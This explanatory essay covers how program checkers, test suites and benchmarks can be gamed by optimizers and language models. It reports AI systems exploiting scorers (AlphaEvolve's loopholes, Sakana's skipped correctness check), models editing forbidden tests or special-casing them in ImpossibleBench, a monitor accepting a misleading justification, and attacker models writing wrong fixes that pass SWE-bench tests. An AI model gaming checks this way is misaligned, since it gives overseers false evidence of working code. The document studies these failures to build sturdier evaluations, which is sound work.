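STOKE started from unoptimized code and matched or beat the output of the compilers GCC and ICC at a high optimization setting. For a multiplication routine used in cryptography, its program was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than GCC's, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. STOKE handled only code without loops.

If the solver works and its model of the processor is accurate, STOKE's validator accepts no wrong programs. Its verdicts can therefore guide the search without becoming less reliable, because the search can't learn to produce wrong programs that pass.

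### What Alive2 checks, and where it stops

Compilers apply thousands of small rewriting rules, and a wrong one can corrupt any program that triggers it. Lopes, Menendez and colleagues (2015), in *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive*, built a tool that either proves such a rule correct or finds a counterexample. They translated more than 300 rules from LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, and found that eight were wrong.

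Alive checks that the new code does only what the old code allowed, so the two need not agree on every input. In some languages overflow is undefined, and the program may do anything after it happens. If doubling x in the original code is guaranteed not to overflow, the compiler may replace "double, then halve" with x, because the two differ only when doubling x overflows. Without that guarantee, the same replacement is a bug.

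Its successor, Alive2, checks the code LLVM actually produces. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran it on LLVM's test suite and found 47 new bugs, 28 of which developers had fixed by publication. Those tests compare the compiler's output with what its developers expected, so they can't reveal a mistake in the expectation. The work also led to eight corrections to LLVM's reference manual. Part of the problem was that the manual did not clearly define some instructions, and a solver can only use the definitions people give it.

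Alive2 is exact only within set bounds. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of the loop's body, so if it makes eight copies and the new code first fails on the ninth iteration, it reports no error. If the solver runs out of time, the check is inconclusive. Lopes and colleagues chose these limits to avoid false alarms, so Alive2 can miss bugs, but the errors it reports are usually real. This suits compiler developers, who have little reason to write code that fails only on the ninth iteration. An optimizer rewarded for passing Alive2 would have a reason to write such code if it ran faster.

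The solver can also be wrong. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) combined formulas with known answers into new formulas whose answers followed from them, then checked whether two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, gave those answers. In four months they found 45 confirmed bugs, 29 of which made a solver give a wrong answer. If a solver wrongly reports that a formula has no solution, an equivalence checker accepts a wrong program.

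Recent language-model optimizers use a model where STOKE used random changes. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite loops so that a processor handles several numbers at once. Tests guided the rewriting, and Alive2 checked the results. The rewritten loops ran between 1.1 and 9.4 times as fast as code from leading compilers, but Alive2 could prove only 38.2% of the benchmark's rewrites correct. The rest include wrong programs and correct ones that were too complicated for the solver. Someone who needs a reliable program can discard all the unproven rewrites, but will lose some correct ones.

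### A condition tested at sampled points

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its extension of FunSearch as a superoptimization agent too. The language model now rewrites whole files of code, and the user supplies the scoring function. One result was a simpler but equivalent circuit for Google's AI chips. In mathematics, the score usually measures an object that the program constructs.

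Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. In most of these experiments, each evolved program was a search that had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it could, and it received that object's score. One call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of candidates, which gave the search that many chances to hit any flaw in the scoring function.

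The team describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scoring instead of real solutions. A typical loophole arises when a condition should hold everywhere but the scorer tests it only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) passes at all eleven points, although it is negative between 0.1 and 0.2. Multiplied by a million, it still passes and falls to −2,500 at 0.15. A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, because a search can still find a function that drops below zero between two neighbouring points.

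Something similar happened on the first problem the team tried, which asks how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the areas numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because the scorer measured it wrongly. Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. That restriction worked on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds.

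Their clearest example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of the pairs. The problem asks for the smallest possible share of triples that form triangles in a very large graph with a given share of all possible edges. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 graphs, each giving one point on a chart of edges against triangles. The scorer joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. AlphaEvolve soon got a smaller area than the one under Razborov's curve, which is impossible.

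The straight lines caused the error. A graph split into two equal halves, with every possible edge between the halves and none inside them, has half of all edges and no triangles. A graph built the same way from three equal groups has two-thirds of all edges, and 2/9 of its triples form triangles. At the midpoint, 7/12 of all edges, the straight line gives a triangle share of 1/9, or about 0.111. Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 0.119, so AlphaEvolve gets credit for a graph that cannot exist. The search placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the curve as possible.

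The team replaced the lines with a bound that always holds. Deleting edges never creates triangles, and adding a share d of all possible edges raises the triangle share by at most about 3d. Adding edges to the two-group graph therefore gives a graph with 7/12 of the edges and a triangle share of at most 3 × 1/12, or 0.25. Deleting edges from the three-group graph gives one with a share of at most 0.222. The scorer uses the smaller figure, which is nearly double the true minimum but can never fall below it. AlphaEvolve could then lower its score only by proposing better graphs, and it converged on the correct curve.

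The team noticed the flaw because they knew the answer. On an open problem, the same score would have looked like a record.

A surprising outcome sometimes exposes a human mistake instead. Another problem asks which pairs of constants make a certain inequality true for all polynomials of a given degree whose roots add up to zero. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew every such pair, and they asked AlphaEvolve to find polynomials that rule out the others. It failed to rule out some of them. The team then saw that one of their limiting cases needed real roots of equal size, half of them positive and half negative, which is impossible when the number of roots is odd. They conjectured stronger inequalities, which Tang later proved. Without the explanation and the proof, the failed search would have been weak evidence that their list was incomplete.

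Using language models in scoring created a different loophole. In one experiment, evolved programs had to identify a hidden function and could pay to question a cheap language model that knew it. The best programs learned to phrase questions so that the model revealed the formula. The team then limited the model to answering "yes" or "no", which stopped this, although many of its answers were wrong.

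### Exact arithmetic and guaranteed ranges

Even checking a condition at a single point can go wrong, because computers normally round numbers to about 16 digits. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast scorer that used rounded numbers and could accept invalid results, and a slower one that used exact fractions. On a related sphere-packing problem, they had to use extra digits and exact fractions.

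Exact fractions remove rounding errors but don't cover the gaps between points. Interval arithmetic covers those gaps by computing with ranges instead of single numbers. If x is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, x − 0.1 lies between 0 and 0.1, and x − 0.2 lies between −0.1 and 0, so their product lies between −0.01 and 0. A scorer that accepts a function only when the whole range is at or above zero would reject the earlier cheat, no matter how finely it divided the interval.

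The method can also reject good functions. The function x² − x + 0.3 is never below 0.05. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x² between 0 and 1, −x between −1 and 0, and the total between −0.7 and 1.3. This range is valid but too wide to prove that the function stays positive, because the method ignores the fact that x² and −x depend on the same x. Dividing the interval into 25 equal pieces is enough to prove it. A sound scorer therefore needs more computation, and it makes false rejections when it has too little.

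Many of AlphaEvolve's results began with an approximate score and needed a further step:

| Problem | Result of the search | What supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| How many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 spheres, one more than before, with a tiny overlap left by rounding | A proof that an exact arrangement exists close by when the overlap is below about 10⁻²⁰ |
| The largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns | Estimated volume of 1.84, against about 1.77 before | A strict count of cells that stay inside the corridor, which gives at least 1.81 |
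| A constant related to routing traffic around a ring network | At least 1.119, up from 1.1 | A check of all 32,768 combinations of choices for 15 pairs of numbers |
| Sets of points that represent a sphere evenly | Several new sets with an error below 10⁻⁸ | No proof yet that exact sets exist nearby |

The last row is weaker than the others. Georgiev and colleagues call its results high-precision candidates and suggest using software for rigorous numerical computation to certify that an exact solution exists nearby.

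### From tested cases to every case

An exact scorer can also support a narrower claim than people want. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a square grid while leaving exactly one empty cell in every row and column. AlphaEvolve was scored only on grids whose side is a perfect square, such as 36 by 36, and it found programs that were optimal for all of those. One of these programs was optimal for only some of the other sizes.

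Scores on finite cases can also mislead about long-run trends. In a problem about sets of numbers whose sums and products both take few values, AlphaEvolve seemed to beat the best known growth rate when the numbers were around a billion. The team traced the gain to effects at that size that stop mattering as the numbers grow.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve to search for a rank that eventually falls as geometers repeatedly repair sharp points on a shape. Such a rank would prove that the process ends. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve exploited information that changed with time, such as how many new pieces the process had created so far, so the rank could fall simply because steps had passed. Bérczi restricted the information available to the function and tested that equal inputs gave equal outputs.

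A later function broke none of the rules on 71 test shapes. Bérczi turned its pattern into a conjecture and then found a counterexample. After extending the test set to 100 shapes, including the counterexamples, Bérczi obtained a new function with no violations and stated new conjectures. The earlier function also had a perfect score on its 71 shapes, so the new conjectures still need proofs. In a companion paper, *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) relabels each test case at random several times and uses roughly the worst score, so that a program can't benefit from a particular numbering of the points.

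One of the 67 problems went from tested cases to a machine-checked proof. The problem is to find the smallest Kakeya set, a set that contains a line in every direction, in a finite grid whose coordinates wrap around after a prime number p. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build a Kakeya set for any p, and the scorer averaged the sizes of these sets over many large primes. One three-dimensional construction has at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points when dividing p by 4 leaves a remainder of 1. For p = 5, that is at most 53 of the grid's 125 points.

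Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, then derived formulas for the sizes of the sets and wrote proofs of them. The team compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes, which could reveal a mistake but couldn't prove a formula for every prime. In one case, another Google system, AlphaProof, turned the written argument into a complete Lean proof. In four dimensions, the team checked the proof by hand because it used mathematics too advanced for AlphaProof, and because Deep Think gave no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes.

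The scorer was exact but measured only particular sets. Deep Think supplied an argument about all sets of that kind, and Lean's kernel ruled out mistakes in the argument. The pipeline worked because the proof used fairly elementary steps that Lean's library already contained.

### Exact schemes and measured speeds

Some claims about every input can be checked without sampling. Two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di, have the product (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, which seems to need four multiplications. Three are enough, ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), because ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. Multiplying out the brackets confirms this for all numbers.

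*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Alhussein Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searches for matrix multiplication methods. Each method multiplies sums of entries from one matrix by sums of entries from the other, then combines the products. For two 4 × 4 matrices, the answer has 16 entries, and there are 256 ways to pair an entry of the first matrix with an entry of the second. A checker therefore has to compare 4,096 whole-number coefficients with their required values, which are 1 for 64 of them and 0 for the rest. If they all match, the method works on every pair of 4 × 4 matrices.

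AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of Strassen's 49, but it works only in arithmetic where every number is replaced by its remainder after division by 2. An exact check of the coefficients also shows this limit, because they match in this arithmetic but not in ordinary arithmetic.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaDev, a system that searched for short sorting programs, found one that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the previous best. What a program does depends only on the order of its inputs if it only compares and moves them. Three numbers can be in only 13 orders, counting ties, so 13 tests are enough to show whether such a program is correct. LLVM's developers added AlphaDev's routines to their standard library.

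Speed can't be proved in the same way, because it depends on the processor, the data and what else is in memory, so someone has to run the program and time it. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves programs for graphics processors using language models, had made common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, outside users reported that they could not reproduce the results, and one measured code running about three times slower. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, noted that Sakana's own two timing runs had given very different results.

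Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found ways to cheat. One flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory let some programs avoid the correctness check, so they were rewarded for speed without having done the work. The company apologised, strengthened its evaluation code and said it would revise its paper.

A rough lower limit on running time would have caught the most extreme claims without access to the evaluation code. For an operation with a known amount of arithmetic, that limit is the number of steps divided by the chip's top speed. A program that uses the standard method and finishes sooner must have skipped some of the work, just as AlphaEvolve's area below Razborov's curve had to come from graphs that don't exist.

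## How tightly software tests constrain a program

Thirteen tests can prove that a program sorts three numbers correctly, as long as the program only compares and moves them. Most programs can treat every input differently, so no finite set of tests can prove them correct. Suppose a test suite checks a leap-year function on a thousand years. A programmer could change a correct function to give the wrong answer for one untested year, and the function would still pass. The same is true for every other untested year, so the suite accepts infinitely many wrong programs.

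Every finite test suite has this weakness, but some catch far more wrong programs than others. Engineers compare suites by coverage, which is the share of the program's code that the tests run, and by mutation score, which is the share of small deliberate changes to the program that make at least one test fail.

### A leap-year function

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. In the programming language Python, the rule fits on one line, where % gives the remainder after division:

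`return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)`

Suppose the suite has two tests, one expecting "yes" for 2024 and one expecting "no" for 2023. Both run the function's only line, so coverage is 100%. To find the mutation score, a tool makes altered copies of the function, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. The table shows what four mutants and one other wrong program return for the two tested years and for 1900 and 2000.

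| Program | 2024 | 2023 | 1900 | 2000 | Tests that catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | yes | no | no | yes | |
| "And" changed to "or" | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2023, 1900 |
| Always answers "yes" | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2023, 1900 |
| Without the 100-year rule | yes | no | yes | yes | 1900 |
| Without the 400-year rule | yes | no | no | no | 2000 |
| Lookup table of these four years | yes | no | no | yes | None |

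The two original tests catch two of the four mutants, a mutation score of 50%. They miss the other two because neither 2024 nor 2023 is divisible by 100. Adding tests for 1900 and 2000 raises the score to 100%, while coverage stays at 100%.

A lookup table that answers "yes" for 2024 and 2000 and "no" for every other year passes all four tests, although it is wrong about all other leap years, including 2028. The mutation score doesn't reflect this, because a tool that makes small changes to a correct function won't produce a lookup table.

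A grader can easily catch the table by drawing twenty years at random after receiving the program and comparing its answers with those of a trusted function. The table fails on every leap year it doesn't list, and about a quarter of all years are leap years, so the grader catches it more than 99% of the time. But the same test catches the mutant without the 400-year rule less than 5% of the time, because that mutant is wrong in only one year out of 400. Random tests are good at catching programs that ignore the problem, but tests chosen with the help of mutants are better for programs that are almost right.

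### Programmers who are nearly right

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, justified mutation testing with two assumptions. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so their mistakes resemble small changes to a correct program. The second is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones, because a complex fault is usually a combination of simple ones.

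The first assumption is reasonable for a person writing a leap-year function, who might forget the 400-year rule. It fails for an optimizer, which keeps whatever passes the tests, however little it resembles a correct program. The second assumption doesn't cover such programs, since a lookup table isn't a combination of small slips. A high mutation score is therefore good evidence that a suite will catch honest mistakes but weak evidence that it will catch exploits. Language models produce both, because they learned from human code and often make human mistakes, and training on test results can also reward them for programs that only fit the tests.

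Research on the two measures mostly concerns human programmers. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, found that suites with more tests or higher coverage caught more faults. But larger suites also tend to have higher coverage. When they compared suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness fell to between low and moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, which track more than whether a line ran, did not predict effectiveness any better. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but not as a target. A coverage target is easy to game, because a test that runs code without checking the result adds coverage but can't catch a wrong answer.

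*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, is more favourable to coverage. It compared test suites from a large set of real projects and found that statement coverage, the simplest kind, best predicted how many mutants a suite catches. The two findings are compatible because the second study tested how well coverage measures the quality of a project's one suite, without holding the number of tests fixed.

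Both studies judged suites by the mutants they caught, so neither shows that coverage or mutants predict real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested whether mutants do, using bugs that developers had found and fixed in open-source programs. Suites that caught more mutants tended to catch more of the real bugs, even after allowing for coverage. Mutants may represent some faults better than others, and Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose a method for estimating how well a set of mutants represents a given fault. But people made the bugs in the 2014 study, so it doesn't show that mutants predict what an optimizer will find.

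### Repairs that deleted the feature

Automatic repair programs were among the first optimizers to use test suites as verifiers. GenProg starts from a program that fails at least one test, tries many changes to its code, and keeps a version that passes every test. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the reported repairs of GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. Most of the repairs did not pass the tests, and had been accepted because the software that evaluated them contained errors.

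The repairs that did pass were mostly wrong. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) gives the counts for a benchmark of 105 defects:

| System | Defects with a correct repair | Defects with only wrong repairs that pass | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 2 | 16 | 11% |
| RSRepair | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| AE | 3 | 24 | 11% |

Most of the repairs that passed, including all the correct ones, were each equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality. If a feature crashes on one input and the only test of that feature uses that input, a program without the feature may pass. Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove code, to see how much the search contributed. Kali produced at least as many correct repairs as each of the other three systems.

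Deleting code is sometimes the correct fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a bug in a PHP text-comparison function, for which Kali disabled a check that the developers also removed in their own fix. Passing the tests is therefore some evidence, though weak, that a patch from such a system is correct, and someone who reads the patch can usually tell whether it deletes something useful.

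Mutation testing might have predicted these failures. Deleting a statement is a common way to make a mutant, so a mutation tool would probably have made many of the same wrong changes, and a suite that accepted them would have had a low mutation score. Coverage also mattered, since deleting code that no test runs doesn't change the test results. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) summarises a study of GenProg and RSRepair, which found that wrong repairs often broke functions with few tests, and that suites with higher coverage led to better repairs. Mutation score and coverage are more informative for these systems than for language models because these systems make small changes to a program that mostly works.

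### Eighty times as many tests

Researchers have widely used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with an average of 9.6 tests each, to compare language models. In one exercise, a function must return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly and then converted the list to a set, which doesn't preserve order. On the original tests, the output happened to be in the right order.

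*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system for writing more tests. ChatGPT first read the reference solution and suggested about 30 difficult inputs per exercise. EvalPlus then made about a thousand more by mutating these inputs slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs. The final suites averaged 764 tests per exercise, 80 times as many as before.

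With the new tests, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Among the 26 models, the largest relative fall was 19.3% when each model had one random attempt, and 28.9% when an exercise counted as solved if any of 100 attempts passed. The ranking also changed. ChatGPT scored at least as well as two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, on the original tests, but both did better than it on the larger suites.

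Running 764 tests per exercise is slow, so Liu and colleagues looked for small subsets that catch nearly as many wrong programs. They chose tests that run the same branches of the reference solution as the full suite, catch the same mutants of that solution, or catch the same wrong programs by other language models. When choosing tests, they left out programs by the model under evaluation. The closer a pass rate is to the one in the last row, the more of the model's wrong programs the tests caught.

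| Tests | Tests per exercise | GPT-4 pass rate | ChatGPT pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Chosen by coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Chosen by mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Chosen by other models' wrong programs | about 13.8 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| Full suite | 764 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

Of the wrong GPT-4 programs that the full suite caught, tests chosen for coverage caught about a fifth, tests chosen to catch mutants caught almost half, and tests chosen to catch other models' mistakes caught about four-fifths. The last set was larger by only about two tests per exercise. These results suggest that the past mistakes of similar optimizers are the best guide to what an optimizer will get wrong. But this applies only to mistakes that models share, so a model that learns a new exploit during training might pass a suite that catches every mistake its predecessors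 made.

### Wrong fixes for real bugs

Tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real projects, where a fix may touch several files and the tests check only part of the behaviour users want. In the first version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) reported that an attacker found a known-wrong fix that passes the tests on 28.5% of a sample of these tasks, a figure Gupta and Joshi repeat. Rajan has since lowered it to 22.4% and found that a stronger attacker succeeds far more often.

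Rajan gave a language model the description of a bug, the tests that a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the real fix. The model had to write changes that pass the tests without fixing the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed 127 changes for 49 tasks, and 25 changes, spread over 14 tasks, passed. The first version of the audit counted all 14 tasks as exploitable. Rajan then compared each passing change with the real fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 further inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the supposed exploits were the real fix, in one case with a trivial rewording. That left 11 exploitable tasks, or 22.4% of the 49.

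Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same instructions, found a passing change that behaves differently from the real fix on 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three separate runs, an average of 57.8%. It succeeded on 35 tasks in at least one run. Both models faced the same tests, so the tests would already have accepted these changes, and a stronger search found more of them. Rajan therefore recommends naming the attacker whenever such a rate is reported.

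These rates depend on what counts as wrong, because a change that differs from the official fix may be a valid alternative. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The attacker also had an excerpt from the real fix, an advantage that a model in training would not have. Without the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of the tasks, and 31% of its passing changes were the real fix. When a fix is short, the easiest way to pass the tests may be to fix the bug, even for a model that is trying not to. The sample covers only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

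Rajan found similar weaknesses in newer benchmarks. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them, and found an exploit for 23. One passing program was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained a table of the 16 tested queries, much like the lookup table of leap years. DeepSWE had exploits for 9 of 112 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks, had them for 2 of 62.

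### How often ordinary passes are wrong

Rajan also measured how often wrong programs pass when a model is trying to solve the task, which an attacker's success rate does not show. The coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on 5,016 attempts whose changes had passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the changes that differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% of them gave different results on a case that the bug report describes. A language model read those changes and judged that 6.9% of the 873 were wrong fixes, while most of the others it read differed in harmless ways, such as the order of the output. No person labeled the cases, but a second model reviewed them without seeing the first model's verdicts. The two models agreed that 6.4% of the 873 changes were wrong, and at least one of them called 10.5% wrong.

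Some of the wrong fixes resemble deliberate exploits. One added a special case for the exact path that the test checks. Another detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. Others were ordinary bad programming, such as a change that loaded only 400 of 589 components. On a newer training set from NVIDIA, Rajan found that 2.3% of 384 rewarded attempts were wrong fixes, and considers this a lower bound.

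Estimates of how many passing programs are wrong vary much more for strong models. Rajan confirmed errors in 12 (0.9%) of 1,344 passing programs by the five best models with published results on DeepSWE. TestJack, a system that writes extra tests for requirements a program may have missed, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. Rajan notes that the two studies used different models and attempts and confirmed errors differently. Rajan counted a program as wrong only if running it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three language-model reviews agreed that it was wrong, so the count probably misses some errors. TestJack keeps any extra test that the reference solution passes, even if the test demands something the task didn't ask for, so its count may be too high. The real rate could be almost anywhere between the two until someone applies both methods to the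 same programs and has people check the disagreements.

Across 134 published sets of results on SWE-bench Verified, models scored 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that have exploits than on other tasks of equal difficulty. Most of this gap reflects whether the attacker could pass a task at all, because tasks that are easy to cheat on are mostly just easy to pass. When Rajan pooled three runs of the attacker and compared the exploitable tasks only with others that it could pass, a modest difference remained.

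Neither coverage nor the mutation score measures whether a model can read the answer, so a suite could catch every mutant and still accept a copied solution. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that engineers made 305 repairs to 114 collections of training tasks during one large reinforcement-learning run, even though they had checked the tasks beforehand. One collection included the names of hidden tests in its feedback, another exposed the real fix through the project's version history, and a third left reference solutions on a branch that the model could open.

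### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests also reject correct programs. Rajan cites two audits by OpenAI. The first examined 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The second estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, before the repairs that produced its second version. When a test demands a detail the description never mentions, a program can pass only by luck or with outside knowledge, such as a memory of the published fix. A pass on such a task is therefore more suspicious than a pass on a fair one.

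The reference solutions can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues found errors in 18 of HumanEval's 164. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid, but it rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests revealed the error. If EvalPlus had used that solution to generate expected outputs, correct programs would have failed, so the team first rewrote and tested all the reference solutions.

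Adding tests can replace false acceptances with false rejections, especially if a language model writes them. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write tests that would block the exploits it had found, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. Having a language model judge the tests did not solve the problem. The judge approved 92 tests. Rajan could check 61 of these approvals by running the test on both the correct fix and the exploit, and 30 of the 61 were wrong. In one run the judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were secure, but only one was.

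Running each new test on both the correct fix and the exploit works much better as a filter. The test is useful only if the fix passes and the exploit fails. With this rule, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes eventually found in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data. Zeng and colleagues similarly protect legitimate solutions by replaying them after each repair. But the rule ensures only that one correct program passes, so a test could meet it and still reject a different correct program.

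### Changing the answers, then the tests

Rajan adapted mutation testing to scripts that grade programs whose output is data rather than code. For 40 scientific tasks, an ordinary program with no language model damaged the correct output in known ways, such as rescaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or cutting off the end, to make 780 wrong outputs in total. The graders for 35 tasks accepted nothing that was clearly wrong. Four accepted outputs that the program had scaled or corrupted beyond the stated precision. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows in each table and its minimum value, so it gave full marks even when the locations of the minimum were missing.

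A model-based attack had found none of these flaws. Sonnet 5.5 had an hour per task to fool the graders without reading their tests, and it failed on all 61 tasks that finished, including four of the five with loose graders. A failed attack is weak evidence that a grader is strict, because a search looks for a shortcut it can use, while mutation checks how much error the grader tolerates. An engineer can also make the mutants with almost no effort.

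*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and changes the tests so that they contradict the task descriptions. In one version, a test expects a wrong value, such as 5 where the description implies 4. In the other, two tests expect different results from the same call. The instructions tell the model to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. A model that follows these instructions cannot pass, so every pass is a false acceptance, and the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

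To confirm that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, Zhong and colleagues checked that neither the real fix nor the unchanged program passes the altered tests. They kept 349 tasks in each version. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks when the tests had one wrong value and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the 103 contest problems whose tests had one wrong value. Stronger models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. All these models were released in 2025 or earlier.

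Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, although the instructions forbade this. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. They wrote code for the particular test, made an object that counts as equal to anything, or returned a different result on the second call. These three methods can pass tests the agent has not changed, so protecting the test files is not enough. When the files were read-only, Opus 4.1 cheated much less, but other models continued to cheat in other ways.

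Small changes to the task had large effects:

- On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. The strict instructions lowered o3's rate from above 85% only to 33%.
- On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. When the model could also end the attempt by reporting a problem, the rate fell to 9%. That option had much less effect on Opus 4.1.
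- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.

The results measure what models do when no honest solution can pass, so they don't show what share of passes on ordinary tasks are cheats, since many models solve those tasks honestly. They are more informative about tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where honest attempts usually fail and a surprising pass most needs an explanation.

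Reading the attempts is not a reliable substitute for better tests. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 to identify the cheats, the models caught 86% to 89% on the contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the program was supposed to stop using an outdated setting, according to the description, but the altered test required it to prefer that setting. Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the altered test and justified it as preserving compatibility with older versions. The monitoring model accepted this justification.

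## What happens when a test set or leaderboard is reused

A model's score on a sampled benchmark estimates how often it would be right on the population of similar questions. If researchers train the model without seeing the test set and score it once, the estimate is unbiased. With 10,000 questions, the score will be within one percentage point of the true rate at least 95% of the time.

Most researchers score a model on a test set, change the model and score it again, and thousands of people may do this with the same questions for a decade. The optimizer is then the research community. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse because each attempt depends on earlier scores. The models are no longer independent of the questions, so the one-point margin no longer holds.

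### A thousand guessers

Suppose 1,000 people answer a test of 10,000 yes/no questions by tossing coins. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The best score will be about 51.6%. This is the same selection effect as in picking the best of n outputs, and it is fairly small.

An analyst who sees all 1,000 scores can do much better by reversing every answer of each guesser who scored below half, then taking a majority vote on each question. After the reversals, the guessers score about 50.4% on average, so a typical question gets about 504 correct votes out of 1,000. Chance moves that number by about 16 votes either way, so the right answer wins on about 60% of the questions. The vote therefore scores about 60% on this test but 50% on new questions, because the reversals contain information only about this test's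 answers.

Every score the analyst saw was accurate. Each one revealed a little about the answer key, and the vote combined a thousand of these hints. The attacker in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) drops the guessers who scored below half instead of reversing them. That leaves about 500 voters, whose combined vote would score about 57% here.

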